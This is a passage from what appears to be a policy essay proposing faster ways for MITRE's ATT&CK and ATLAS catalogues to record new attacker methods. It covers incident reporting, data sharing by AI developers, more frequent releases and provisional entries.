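Better incident reporting would help with delays like the first. The European Union's NIS2 directive requires important organisations to give the authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. But these reports go to national authorities, which don't have to publish the attackers' methods. An anonymous summary of any behaviour that fitted no ATT&CK entry would be more useful to other defenders, and would help to estimate how much attacker behaviour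 ATT&CK doesn't list. Reporting deadlines don't help with break-ins that the victim hasn't noticed.

AI developers can sometimes see an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic shares attackers' techniques and its findings with partners in government and industry. If several developers also used the same definitions to count behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't list, researchers could see whether it was becoming more common. The counts would miss anyone who ran a downloadable model on their own computer. MITRE would also have to decide whether a request to a chatbot is evidence that a real adversary has used a method.

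MITRE can fix delays after publication. If new methods appear at random times, twice-yearly releases add an average wait of three months, while monthly releases like those of ATLAS add about two weeks. MITRE has also shown it can work much faster. It published its study of attacks on OpenClaw 15 days after the first case it examined, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists rapid response among ATLAS's new capabilities.

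MITRE could also publish provisional ATT&CK entries, each with an identifier, a short description and a grade for the evidence. Analysts could then label a new method consistently while MITRE decided whether to make its entry permanent. The CVE programme for software flaws already lets organisations reserve a number before they release the details. To limit false alarms, MITRE could remove a provisional entry if no real attack used the method within, say, two years. It could also keep provisional entries out of the standard coverage map so that companies didn't rush to mark them as covered.
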